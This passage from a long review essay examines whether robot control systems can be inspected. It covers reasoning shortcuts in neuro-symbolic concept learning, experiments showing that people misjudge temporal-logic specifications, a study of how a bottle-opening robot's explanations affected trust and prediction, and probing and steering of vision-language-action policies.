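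After training, an inspector could try to work out what each symbol means and rename it. This works if the network has consistently swapped two concepts, but not if it has merged them. In 21 of the 27 mappings for the driving rule, the extractor gives at least two different states the same report, and renaming can't separate them.

Another approach is to make the system report which concepts are uncertain. Ordinary neuro-symbolic systems don't do this well because, according to Marconato and colleagues, they tend to assign very high confidence even to concepts with the wrong meaning. A threshold like the Baxter's would therefore offer little protection.

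A method called bears instead trains several extractors, usually five to ten, and favours different solutions that all give correct decisions. One extractor might classify pedestrians as red lights while another classifies red lights as pedestrians. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for both concepts but high confidence for green lights, which all the extractors have to recognise in the same way. People can use this to see which concepts to distrust and where new labels would help most, but the method doesn't correct the concepts, and it requires training several networks instead of one.

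A single ordinary extractor can't easily express this kind of uncertainty. Suppose it detects a hazard that must be either a pedestrian or a red light, and gives each a probability of 0.5. If the inference layer treats them as independent, it gives "go" a probability of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, the chance that neither is present, even though both possibilities require the car to stop. Training on decisions penalises this answer and rewards a confident guess. Marconato and colleagues describe a newer method, NeSyDM, which avoids the problem by filling in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on the others. It needs only one network and matches or improves on bears in experiments.

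### Safety predicates for a real robot

NEUPRO, a system that judges whether a robot's surroundings are safe, learns its predicates in a way that could allow shortcuts. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents it along with REASON, a dataset of images of a real robot near people and household objects. Experts write the safety rules, one of which classifies a scene as unsafe if the robot is holding scissors and the scissors are close to a person.

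An existing object detector, Grounding DINO, first finds the objects that the rules mention. A small network then estimates how true each predicate is, for example 0.9 for holding(robot, scissors). NEUPRO multiplies the values of a rule's conditions to get a score for the rule. During training, it compares its results with labels for whether the scene satisfies each relevant rule, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. People therefore don't have to label every predicate in every image.

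Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so the score doesn't change if the network swaps "holding" and "close". If their values are 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.18 either way. Taken alone, a rule that requires both conditions also has 27 possible mappings, because one state is unsafe and the other three are safe.

NEUPRO's design probably removes many of these mappings. The detector already names the objects, so the network is unlikely to confuse scissors with a person. The labels also specify which rule a scene breaks, which is more informative than a single "unsafe" label. Several rules can share a predicate, which helps in the same way as adding the ambulance task. But the paper doesn't count the remaining mappings and cites no work on reasoning shortcuts. Engineers could apply a check like that of Takemura and colleagues to NEUPRO's rules.

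Ye and colleagues did provide the right kind of evidence by testing eight predicates directly, including whether an object is hidden and whether something points at a person. NEUPRO was more accurate on them than two vision-language models. However, they used only five test images for each predicate. If each image were an independent test, a predicate that was wrong 20% of the time would still pass all five about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). To rule out a swap between "holding" and "close", the images would also need to show scissors in the gripper far from anyone, and scissors lying next to a person.

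As further evidence, the researchers trained predicates on one task and reused them in another, where accuracy remained high. A predicate with the wrong meaning would often fail this test, as the driving system's did in the ambulance, but only if the new rule distinguishes the concepts that the old rule let the network confuse.

NEUPRO judged safety correctly 92% to 100% of the time on seven separate tasks, compared with 79% to 98% for ordinary networks trained separately on each task to output only "safe" or "unsafe". With all the tasks combined, it scored 92%. The better of the two vision-language models scored 55%, but both were small, so this is weak evidence of how the best current ones would perform.

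NEUPRO also distinguished between holding a cup above a laptop, which is unsafe, and holding a towel there, which is safe. It could do this because people had supplied the background knowledge that cups are hard and towels are soft. If this knowledge is missing, or the detector fails to detect an object, NEUPRO may miss the danger. It also processes one still image at a time, so it can't determine whether an object is about to fall.

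### Robots with directly labelled concepts

Defenders of hybrid robots can reply that many of these robots don't learn concepts from decisions. The planning system of Shen and colleagues, for example, uses pretrained models to identify objects, and the Tufts robot has a separate detector to estimate where the blocks are. Training a detector on images in which people have marked the objects doesn't reward it for labelling a pedestrian as a red light. The detector can still make ordinary mistakes, as the Tempe classifier did, but engineers can measure how often by testing it on more labelled images.

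This reply is largely right. The theory of reasoning shortcuts applies mainly to concepts that training never checks directly, so the 27 mappings are not a reason to distrust every hybrid. But labeling concepts directly gives up one advantage of neuro-symbolic learning, that the rules can replace many of the labels. Engineers also have to choose a suitable vocabulary of concepts in advance, as Marra and colleagues note.

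A pretrained vision-language model can produce the labels more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues cite evidence that such models can get even basic visual concepts wrong. A system that learns both its concepts and its rules can also get both wrong and still give the right answers. Concept labels help such a system less, because it may learn the wrong rule even when its concepts are accurate.

Labels made by people can have misleading names too. Andolfi and Giunchiglia explain that BDD-OIA marks a person as present only if that person caused the car to stop. They show two frames with pedestrians crossing the road. The first has the "person" label because the pedestrians are the only reason to stop. The second doesn't, because the traffic light is also red and the car is stopping for the light.

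A network that reproduced these labels perfectly would output a red light and no person for the second frame. An ambulance using this output in an emergency would drive through the red light towards the people crossing, as it would if the network had learned a reasoning shortcut. A test against the dataset's labels would score the output as correct.

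## Can people read a robot's logical rules? A capture-the-flag experiment

Even if every symbol means what its name suggests, someone still has to work out what the rules allow the robot to do. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, and many papers describe rules written this way as interpretable. Three researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested this claim by asking people whether a robot that followed a given set of rules would always win a game. On average, the participants were wrong more often than right.

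### Rules about time

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes sequences of moments with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Signal temporal logic, or STL, adds time limits and measured quantities such as speed and position. Its two most common operators are:

- $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("always"), which is true at time $t$ if $\varphi$ is true at every moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$.
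- $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("eventually"), which is true at time $t$ if $\varphi$ is true at one or more moments from $t+a$ to $t+b$.

Engineers can nest these operators. With time in seconds, $\mathbf{G}_{[0,600]}(\text{pickup} \to \mathbf{F}_{[0,120]}\,\text{delivered})$ means that for every pickup in the next ten minutes, a delivery must follow within two minutes of that pickup.

A specification is a formula that states what a robot must do. It divides all possible plans into those that are permitted and those that are not, but it doesn't determine which permitted plan the robot follows.

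Suppose a robot starts at square (0, 0) of a grid and has to reach (6, 0) within 30 steps. It can move one square per step. A red opponent stands still at (3, 3), and the robot loses if it comes within one square of the opponent, diagonals included. An engineer writes:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}(y \le 1)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}(x = 6 \wedge y = 0)$$

The robot must stay in the bottom two rows for the first ten steps, and it must reach the goal by step 30. This looks safe, because the bottom rows are out of the opponent's reach and the robot can walk straight to the goal in six steps. But the formula also permits this plan:

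| Steps | Robot's movement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 10 | Wanders around rows 0 and 1, ending at (3, 1) | Safe |
| 11 | Moves up to (3, 2) | Next to the opponent, so the robot loses |
| 12 to 16 | Continues through (4, 2), (5, 2), (6, 2) and (6, 1) to (6, 0) | Meets the specification, but too late to win |

Changing the 10 to 30 would rule out every losing plan. But a reader can notice the problem only if they stop thinking about what a sensible robot would do and look for the worst thing the formula allows.

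### Sixty-two people and thirty judgements each

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave people problems of this kind. In their game, a blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved. Of the 62 participants, 13 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to specify and check systems. Most of the others were volunteers from the general public.

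Participants first learned the rules of the game and the notation, and practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 specifications, drawn at random from 60, by choosing one of three answers:

- Valid: every permitted plan wins.
- Invalid, because no plan can meet the specification.
- Invalid, because some permitted plan loses.

They also rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers paid them for every correct one.

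The experiment presented specifications in three formats. The first was the raw formula. The second replaced the symbols with English words, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested parts. The third was a decision tree, a format that other researchers have called intrinsically interpretable.

Participants got 45% of their answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%.

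The participants leaned towards answering "valid". They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for those that permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the example above, such a person would find the six-step walk and approve the specification. Wrongly approving a specification is the more dangerous error, because a safety check is meant to find the plans that go wrong.

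Expertise helped only a little. Familiarity with formal methods had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the score, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The experts were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

### Why plain English did not help

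The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't have been the only problem. In English, the example would be something like "always, from step 0 to step 10, stay in row 1 or below", and readers could just as easily overlook what happens at step 11.

Everyday words may even cause problems. Siu and colleagues cite older experiments on Z, another specification language, in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when the rules referred to real things. The same could happen with a household robot's rules, which would constantly refer to real things.

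Complexity had no significant effect either, but this result is weaker. The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and people tended to make slightly more errors on the longer and more deeply nested ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would do as well with several pages of rules as with one line.

Restructuring a formula might help readers where rewording it does not. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) splits long LTL formulas into levels. One of its example tasks is to place a circle, then a diamond and a star in either order, and finally a heart. The standard formula puts every pickup, placement and ordering condition into a single expression. In the hierarchical version, the top line gives only the order of the three subtasks, and each subtask has its own short formula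 underneath.

People matched hierarchical formulas to the right description 86.3% of the time, compared with 65.0% for standard ones. They were also faster with hierarchical formulas, averaging 47 seconds instead of 78. But the experiment covered only four tasks, and the two versions of a task weren't exactly equivalent. Luo and Liu also excluded five of their 25 participants for low accuracy, so we can learn little from the results about people who struggle with the notation. And participants only had to choose the best of four descriptions, so someone could correctly match the formula in the grid example to "stay low for ten steps, then reach the goal" without noticing that the formula permits a losing plan.

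### Showing your work

One possible remedy is to make people think through some plans before they answer. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tried this with 55 new participants. The game had the same winning conditions as the grid example, and each person judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

Two groups had to draw example paths before answering. They needed three paths that met the specification and won to answer "valid", or one that met the specification and lost to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification. A control group just answered the questions.

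| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Each group had only about 15 people after the researchers excluded those who had given up, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, drawing paths took nearly twice as long and at best helped a little. The overall average of 65% isn't an improvement on the 45% in the first experiment, because guessing between two answers gives 50% on average.

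The paths people drew suggest why the exercise had so little effect. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that met it than people who correctly rejected it. They understood the constraints well enough to follow them, but it is easy to find three winning paths even when the specification also allows a losing one. Hurley and colleagues think that drawing paths may have focused people on a small part of what the specification allowed.

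One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that training people to look for such cases might help, and that lawyers or forensic accountants, who do this for a living, might outperform logicians. They didn't find a significant difference between valid and invalid specifications this time, so the bias towards "valid" may depend on how the researchers ask the question.

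### Mistakes about single operators

Some readers make an earlier mistake and misunderstand what an operator means. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying this after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it.

Students who had taken classes on LTL and 29 researchers who had used it translated short formulas into English. The students were wrong 23% to 24% of the time and the researchers 15%. Both groups made more mistakes writing formulas, where the students got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%.

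People often left out "always" or assumed it was there. The formula "person_near → stop" applies only to the first moment. If nobody is near the robot when it starts, the formula is satisfied even if the robot runs into someone a minute later. The correct rule is "always (person_near → stop)". In ordinary English, "if a person is near, stop" applies the whole time, so the mistake is easy to make.

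Many readers also misunderstood "until". In LTL, "wait until the door opens" requires the door to open at some point, but they thought that waiting forever would satisfy it.

Even specialists make such errors. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave similar questions to people at a research symposium on temporal logic and to some of their colleagues. The participants were wrong about 20% of the time when describing formulas and 34% when writing them. Some questions tested a subtle difference between two versions of LTL, which probably made them harder than those that come up in everyday use. The team has since used its catalogue of mistakes to build an automated tutor, described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025).

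### Claims that nobody had tested

Siu and colleagues also examined how other researchers had supported the claim that temporal logic is interpretable. They searched an academic database for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made this claim. Three cited social science research to support their approach. A single search will have missed some papers, but none of the 25 tested whether anyone other than its authors could interpret the specifications.

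*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It describes a system that lets people ask about a simulated driving agent's behaviour through simple temporal-logic queries. Participants with no training in logic did well at both interpreting and writing queries. Their main errors were confusing "behind" with "in front of" and ignoring some of the constraints. So people can use temporal logic to ask what an agent does in particular situations, even if they can't reliably foresee everything a specification permits.

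### Foreseeing every plan or following one decision

Siu and colleagues conclude that formal specifications are not inherently interpretable enough to be useful for validation, and the two experiments support this. But neither experiment included a neural network, so they can't show whether rules are easier or harder to inspect than an end-to-end policy. The equivalent task would be to examine a VLA's billions of parameters and decide whether the robot could ever lose the game. Nobody could do that by reading the parameters, so people would have to watch the robot play many times, which they could also do with a robot that follows rules.

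Like the safety engineer with 2,000 rules to check, the participants had to consider everything the rules allowed. Following the reasons for a single decision, such as the Baxter's choice of a block, should be easier.

The closest evidence on that easier task comes from questions that asked people whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. At the symposium, Greenman and colleagues found that people got only 8% of these wrong. Checking a sequence differs from following a derivation, but both involve a single case with all the details filled in. The bias towards approval may still matter, because when Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data, they found that people had more trouble recognising sequences that broke a formula than sequences that satisfied it.

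The low scores are therefore evidence against the idea that a person can approve a robot's rules by reading them, but they are much weaker evidence about whether rules help after something has gone wrong. They are also relevant to end-to-end robots, because some researchers summarise a neural policy's behaviour in temporal logic, and people would have to read those summaries too.

### Leaving the check to software

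Defenders of explicit rules can also reply that software could do this check, as it could for the household robot. If $\varphi$ is the specification and $\psi$ is a formula for winning the game, a program can search for a path that satisfies

$$\varphi \wedge \neg\psi.$$

Any such path is a losing plan that the specification permits. If the program searches every possibility and finds none, the specification is valid. In the grid example, the program would soon find a path that leaves the bottom rows after step 10. Fatigue would not affect its search, and it would not stop at the first winning plan.

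This is a strong reply, but the search can become very slow. A common first step is to convert the formula into a graph called an automaton. Luo and Liu could not finish this conversion within an hour for one complex task written as a single formula. Splitting the formula into levels made the conversion manageable, so a structure that helps people may also help software.

A more basic limit is that someone has to write $\psi$. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether those requirements match what people want. Hurley and colleagues chose winning a game as the goal because it is easy to state exactly, and they acknowledge that software could check it. They give "watch out for nearby cyclists" as an example of a goal that is much harder to put into a formula. If an engineer forgets the "always" in $\psi$, the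 program will correctly check the wrong requirement. Greenman and colleagues point out that if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way, no counterexample will reveal the mistake.

Language models can now help write the formulas. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) describes a system that turns a person's request into STL, translates the formula back into plain language and asks whether that is what the person meant. In one case, the request was to keep a projector room's blind closed for the next five minutes. The model wrote "eventually" instead of "always", and the system described the result as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". After a correction, the model produced the right formula.

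This raised the accuracy of the best models from about 89% to 99% on 500 requirements, with another language model acting as the user. Real users worked through 40 requirements with each of seven models, and accepted a formula in 92.5% to 100% of sessions with the four strongest. Experts checked 634 formulas that the system had accepted and found that five were wrong.

These results are impressive, but they concern whether a formula means what the person asked for. In the grid example, the system might accurately report that the robot will stay in the bottom two rows for ten steps and reach the goal by step 30, and the engineer who wrote the rule would probably accept that description. But the first capture-the-flag experiment suggests that many people reading an English description would not notice the losing plan.

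Showing people specific cases may work better. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes software that compares several formulas that might express what the user wants, finds a sequence of events that some of them allow and others forbid, and asks the user about it. In its example, the user wants a robot to deliver an object after picking it up. The software asks about a robot that picks up twice and then delivers once. The user rejects this, which rules out a formula that would have allowed it. The user judges the doubtful plans one at a time and never has to imagine all the permitted ones.

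## Which explanations people trust: a robot that opens medicine bottles

Siu and colleagues could score their participants because each specification had a correct answer. Many studies of robots that explain themselves instead measure whether people trust the robot afterwards. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) measured both trust and whether people could predict what the robot would do. It separately tested how much each part of the robot contributed to its success, so readers can compare what made the robot work with what made people trust it.

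The robot was a Baxter, the same model that Mota and Sridharan used, and its task was to open medicine bottles, some with safety locks. A video of someone opening such a bottle shows a hand on the cap but not the most important information, which is how hard the hand is pressing.

### A grammar of steps and a network for touch

The robot learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with 26 force sensors. They opened three bottles: one without a lock, one with a push-and-twist cap, and one with a pinch-and-twist cap. In the training data, each demonstration was divided into named actions such as grasp, push, pinch, twist and pull.

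From these sequences, a program learned a grammar, which specifies the orders in which actions may occur, much as a grammar of English does for words. Some nodes in the grammar list steps to perform in order. Others offer alternatives, each with a probability. The learning method looks for a grammar $G$ that makes the demonstrations $x_i$ probable without being too large:

$$p(G \mid X) \propto e^{-\alpha \lVert G \rVert} \prod_i p(x_i \mid G).$$

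Here $X$ is the full set of demonstrations, $\lVert G \rVert$ is the size of the grammar and $\alpha$ sets how heavily larger grammars are penalized. The resulting grammar is small enough to draw as a diagram that a person can follow step by step. But it has no preconditions or effects, so it contains less information than the household robot's description of place(cup, shelf). An inspector could learn from it that a push often comes before a twist, but not that pushing releases the lock.

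The second part is a neural network that predicts the next action from touch. The glove produced 80 numbers describing the hand's position and the forces on it, but the robot's gripper produced four, so the network learned to convert both into the same eight-number code. It uses this code and the current action to estimate the probability of each possible next action. The forces and the action names have plain meanings, but nobody assigned meanings to the eight numbers in the code.

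### How the parser combines the two

A program called a parser combines the grammar's probabilities with the network's. Edmonds (2021), in *Learning How and Why*, a doctoral thesis, illustrates the method with a small example. After a grasp, the grammar gives push a probability of 0.6 and pinch 0.4. The touch readings suggest a pinch:

| Next action | Grammar | Touch network | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
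| Push | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Pinch | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

Pinch comes out ahead by four to one, although push would have scored higher on the grammar alone. The grammar can also rule out an action, however high the touch network scores it. In this example, it doesn't allow a pull straight after a grasp, so the product for pull is zero.

The thesis extends the example to six touch readings in a row. The first two favour grasp, the next two pinch and the last two twist, each with a probability of 0.6. For each sequence the grammar allows, the parser adds up the probabilities of all the ways to divide the readings among the actions. For "grasp, pinch, twist", the most obvious division, with two readings for each action, contributes $0.4 \times 0.6^6 \approx 0.019$. All the divisions together give the sequence a probability of 0.033, about ten times that of "grasp, push, twist". The calculation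 is simpler when the robot is working, because the program has a record of the actions already completed and only the next one is uncertain.

### What made the robot succeed

The researchers tested the grammar alone, the touch network alone and the combination on five bottles, with 31 attempts per bottle. Three of the bottles were used in the demonstrations. Of the two new bottles, one had no lock and the other had a push-and-twist lock of a different size and shape.

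The combination of the grammar and the touch network had the highest success rate on every bottle. Across all five, it did significantly better than the grammar alone (p = 0.0015) and the touch network alone (p < 0.001). The two parts alone did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.72), but the grammar did slightly better on the familiar bottle without a lock, and the touch network did better on the pinch lock. On the new bottles, the grammar did about as well as on similar familiar ones, while the touch network did significantly worse, presumably because the new caps produced different forces.

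The grammar is weak on complicated locks when used alone because its probabilities for the next step depend only on the previous steps, not on whether the cap in the gripper needs a push or a pinch. The researchers had the robot choose each step at random, in proportion to those probabilities.

None of the three versions was an end-to-end policy. Even the touch network chose from a list of named actions, and engineers had designed the movement for each one. The results therefore show that planning and touch work better together, but not that a hybrid opens bottles better than a VLA would. Later robots use similar combinations. For example, *DoorBot* (2025) describes a robot that plans in steps and adjusts to the forces it measures. The robot succeeded in 90% of its attempts on 20 unfamiliar doors.

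### Five groups, two measures

For the study of explanations, 150 students watched two videos of the robot, one in which it opened a bottle and one in which it failed to open the same bottle. The researchers divided them at random into five groups of 30. All the groups saw the same videos, but with different explanations:

- **None:** the video alone.
- **Action steps:** a display of the symbolic planner's steps as the robot carried them out.
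- **Touch:** a picture of the gripper that changed from green to red as the force increased.
- **Steps and touch:** both displays together.
- **Text:** a summary at the end, for example that the robot had succeeded because it pushed the cap three times and twisted it twice.

The students then rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted or believed that the robot had the ability to open a medicine bottle. Next they watched a new video of a successful attempt, this time without any explanation. It stopped after each action, and they had to choose the robot's next action from eight options. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

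| Explanation | Trust rating | Next action predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Action steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Touch | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Steps and touch | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Both groups that saw the action steps gave significantly higher trust ratings than the group with no explanation and the group with text. Adding the touch display made almost no difference, and the display alone did not significantly raise trust or improve prediction, even though the researchers had excluded 13 other students who failed a test of whether they understood it.

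The robot needed the touch network to perform at its best, but showing people what the gripper felt did little to increase their trust. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts that increase trust the most need not be the ones that contribute most to performance. In Smithsonian magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves*, two of the researchers argue that designers therefore have to pursue both trust and performance from the start.

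The evidence about trust is weaker than the evidence about prediction. The researchers compared all ten pairs of the five groups, using the usual significance threshold of 0.05 for each. A strict correction for ten comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.005. The improvement in prediction from the action steps would still be significant, with or without the touch display (p = 0.002 and p = 0.004), but none of the differences in trust would be, since the smallest p-value for trust was 0.019.

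The poor result for text is also weak evidence about written explanations in general. The researchers wrote the summaries themselves, based on the robot's action plan. The summaries gave the number of pushes and twists but didn't explain why that many should open a bottle. They also appeared only at the end, whereas the action steps appeared as the robot moved, so the study can't separate the effects of format and timing.

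### Why trust is a poor measure of inspectability

Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction as a second measure of trust because, they argue, people trust a machine more when they can predict it. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. The students who read the text predicted the robot's actions better than those who had no explanation (p = 0.036), but their trust ratings were slightly lower. That makes sense if prediction measures something closer to understanding, since a person who correctly predicts that the robot will drop every bottle has no reason to trust it.

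The study also does not show whether the higher ratings were more accurate, because it did not compare them with how often the robot succeeded. Every group saw one success and one failure. If the robot opened that bottle 60% of the time, a rating of 82 might be further from the truth than a rating of 70. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) argues that explanations should help people trust a robot to the right degree, and that researchers should measure behaviour, such as whether people rely on the robot, as well as ratings.

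People can also trust an explanation that leaves out what caused the action. In the parser example, the robot chose a pinch over a push because of the touch reading. A display limited to action steps would show only "grasp, pinch, twist", which looks like a sensible plan. It would look just as sensible if a fault made the touch network favour pinching on every cap. Someone inspecting the robot would then learn more from the touch readings, even though the students found them unpersuasive.

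Explanations can also lead people to trust other kinds of AI more than they should. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants saw explanations of a model that predicted students' academic success from race and gender alone, even though better information, such as grades, was available. Adding facts about the training data and the model's overall accuracy made people trust the model more and agree with it more often, though none of those facts revealed how the model worked or whether it was biased. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more an explanation convinced people that a language model's answer was correct, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers.

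A good explanation of a faulty system should reduce trust in it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that better comprehension went with lower trust when models were biased. A display of the Uber car's changing labels before the Tempe crash should also have lowered its engineers' trust, but a study that scored explanations by the trust they produced would have rated that display a failure.

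### Measuring whether people understand

Until recently, researchers had no standard way to measure how transparent people find a robot. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, developed a questionnaire called TOROS for this purpose. They distinguish transparency, which concerns whether people can understand how a robot functions, from trust, which concerns whether they consider it reliable or well-meaning. They began with 64 statements and used the answers of more than 1,200 people to reduce them to 26, in three groups:

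- **Illegibility** (10 statements): how far the robot's functioning and goals are a mystery.
- **Explainability** (7 statements): how clear and useful its explanations are.
- **Predictability** (9 statements): how easy it seems to foresee its next actions.

In one experiment, 901 people watched a video of a humanoid robot called Pepper behaving either transparently or opaquely. The transparent version raised the average score on TOROS, a scale designed to measure robot transparency, by about 2 standard deviations. It raised trust in the robot's performance by only 0.7 standard deviations and moral trust by 0.4.

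TOROS still measures only how transparent a robot seems. In an earlier experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues showed 322 people pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station, and varied its explanations and its predictability separately. Better explanations had a larger effect on how predictable people found the robot than greater predictability did (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.12 for explanations and 0.07 for predictability). The two changes may not have been equally strong, but the result suggests that an explanation can make people feel able to predict a robot whether or not they can.

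People often misjudge how well they understand something, as the confident experts in the capture-the-flag experiment did. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found that people who had seen explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. People may also underestimate their understanding. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) found that its teaching methods had no significant effect on how well people thought they understood a robot's strategy. The researchers suggest that examples contradicting people's beliefs may have made them feel more confused, even while correcting their mistakes.

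Researchers can avoid this problem by asking questions that have correct answers. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested a robot that infers a person's goal and helps them reach it. After watching the robot move, participants had to identify the goal it had inferred. They were right in 54 of 100 trials with ordinary movements, 96 with movements designed to make the goal clearer, and 99 with a stronger version of the same design. Some participants preferred the weaker version of the design because the clearest movements seemed too assertive, so a survey of preferences would have ranked the versions differently from this test of understanding.

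Prediction tests have their own weakness, since people can do well on them without understanding the robot. In the bottle study, students learned the names of the robot's actions and a typical order from the action display, and were then tested on the same bottle. They could do well by remembering that a twist usually follows a push, without knowing what the robot would do if the cap did not move. Questions about an unfamiliar lock would have been a harder test.

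An inspector also needs to explain failures. Every student watched the robot fail once, but the study did not test whether they could explain why. Researchers could plant a fault in either the grammar or the touch network, show people the failed attempt with different explanations, and count how many found the fault. People might need only the action steps to see that the grammar had left out a push, but they would probably need the touch display as well to see that the touch network had misread the force on the cap.

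## Looking inside end-to-end robot policies

A touch display shows the forces that reach a robot's network, but not how the network uses them to choose an action. In an end-to-end policy, almost everything an inspector wants to know is inside the network. Since 2025, researchers have looked there with methods adapted from the study of language models. They read facts from a policy's activations, or change the activations and watch how the robot moves. Others fit logical rules to the network's behaviour without looking inside it.

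### Reading facts from the activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $w$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. If the total is 2, $p$ is 0.88 and the probe classifies the fact as true. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the fact itself. A linear probe can succeed only if the network already represents the fact in an easily readable form.

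Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained linear probes on OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters. They used activations from all 33 layers of its language model, each a list of 4,096 numbers. In ten simulated tasks, the robot had to pick up a black bowl, for instance from between a plate and a small dish, and put it on the plate. The probes had to predict relations such as on(bowl, plate), left-of and inside, whether the gripper was holding the bowl, and which object it should move towards next. The simulator supplied the correct answers.

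The probes were more than 90% accurate in most layers and did much worse only in the first layer. The researchers had expected facts about objects to be clearest in the early layers and facts about actions in the later ones, but they found no such pattern.

They then connected the probes to DIARC, a control system that reasons with symbols. As the robot worked, the system displayed predicates such as grasped(bowl) and highlighted each change. Afterwards, an operator could use a slider to go back through the attempt and compare the predicates with the camera images. DIARC could also use the predicates to detect contradictions, such as a bowl that was both on the plate and inside a drawer. With probes, a VLA can produce a record quite close to a hybrid robot's log.

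The accuracy figures probably overstate how well the probes work, though. Apart from the two bowls, every object started in the same place in all ten tasks, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this made the facts much easier to predict. They discarded facts that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but if a fact is true in 5% of frames, a probe that always answers "false" is still 95% accurate. The data also came only from successful attempts, while an inspector would mostly need the probes after a failure.

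### Facts that the policy does not use

Even a perfect probe shows only that a fact is present in the activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, one that is high when the cup is on the table and one that is high when the cup is on the left. If the later layers calculate the arm's movement from the second activation alone, a probe can still recover on(cup, table) from the first, even though that fact doesn't affect the movement.

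Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave real VLAs several kinds of prompt, including empty ones and ones that told the robot not to do the task. Linear probes on the late layers identified the kind of prompt with more than 99% accuracy. But when told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 attempts. Someone inspecting the activations might therefore detect the "not" in the prompt and wrongly expect the robot to stay still.

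The models did use their instructions for some purposes. On tasks where the scene left several goals open, π0.5 succeeded 92.6% of the time with the right instruction and 5.8% with none. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, dropped from 98% to 12% on the same tasks, but only from 100% to 96% when the scene made the goal fairly obvious. The same information can therefore matter in one scene and not in another. Researchers have to change it and see whether the robot behaves differently to find out whether it matters in a particular case.

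### Steering a robot from inside

One way to do this is steering, in which researchers add a direction $v$ to the activations while the robot is working:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If $v$ really represents "higher", the arm should rise.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in single neurons. Each neuron they studied adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, in proportion to how active it is. The list has the same format as the model's final output, so they could work out which words it would make most likely. For example, the top words for one neuron in the vision-language model on which π0 is based included "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". They then selected groups of neurons whose words related to ideas such as "fast", "slow"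 or "up", and held the activity of those neurons at a fixed level.

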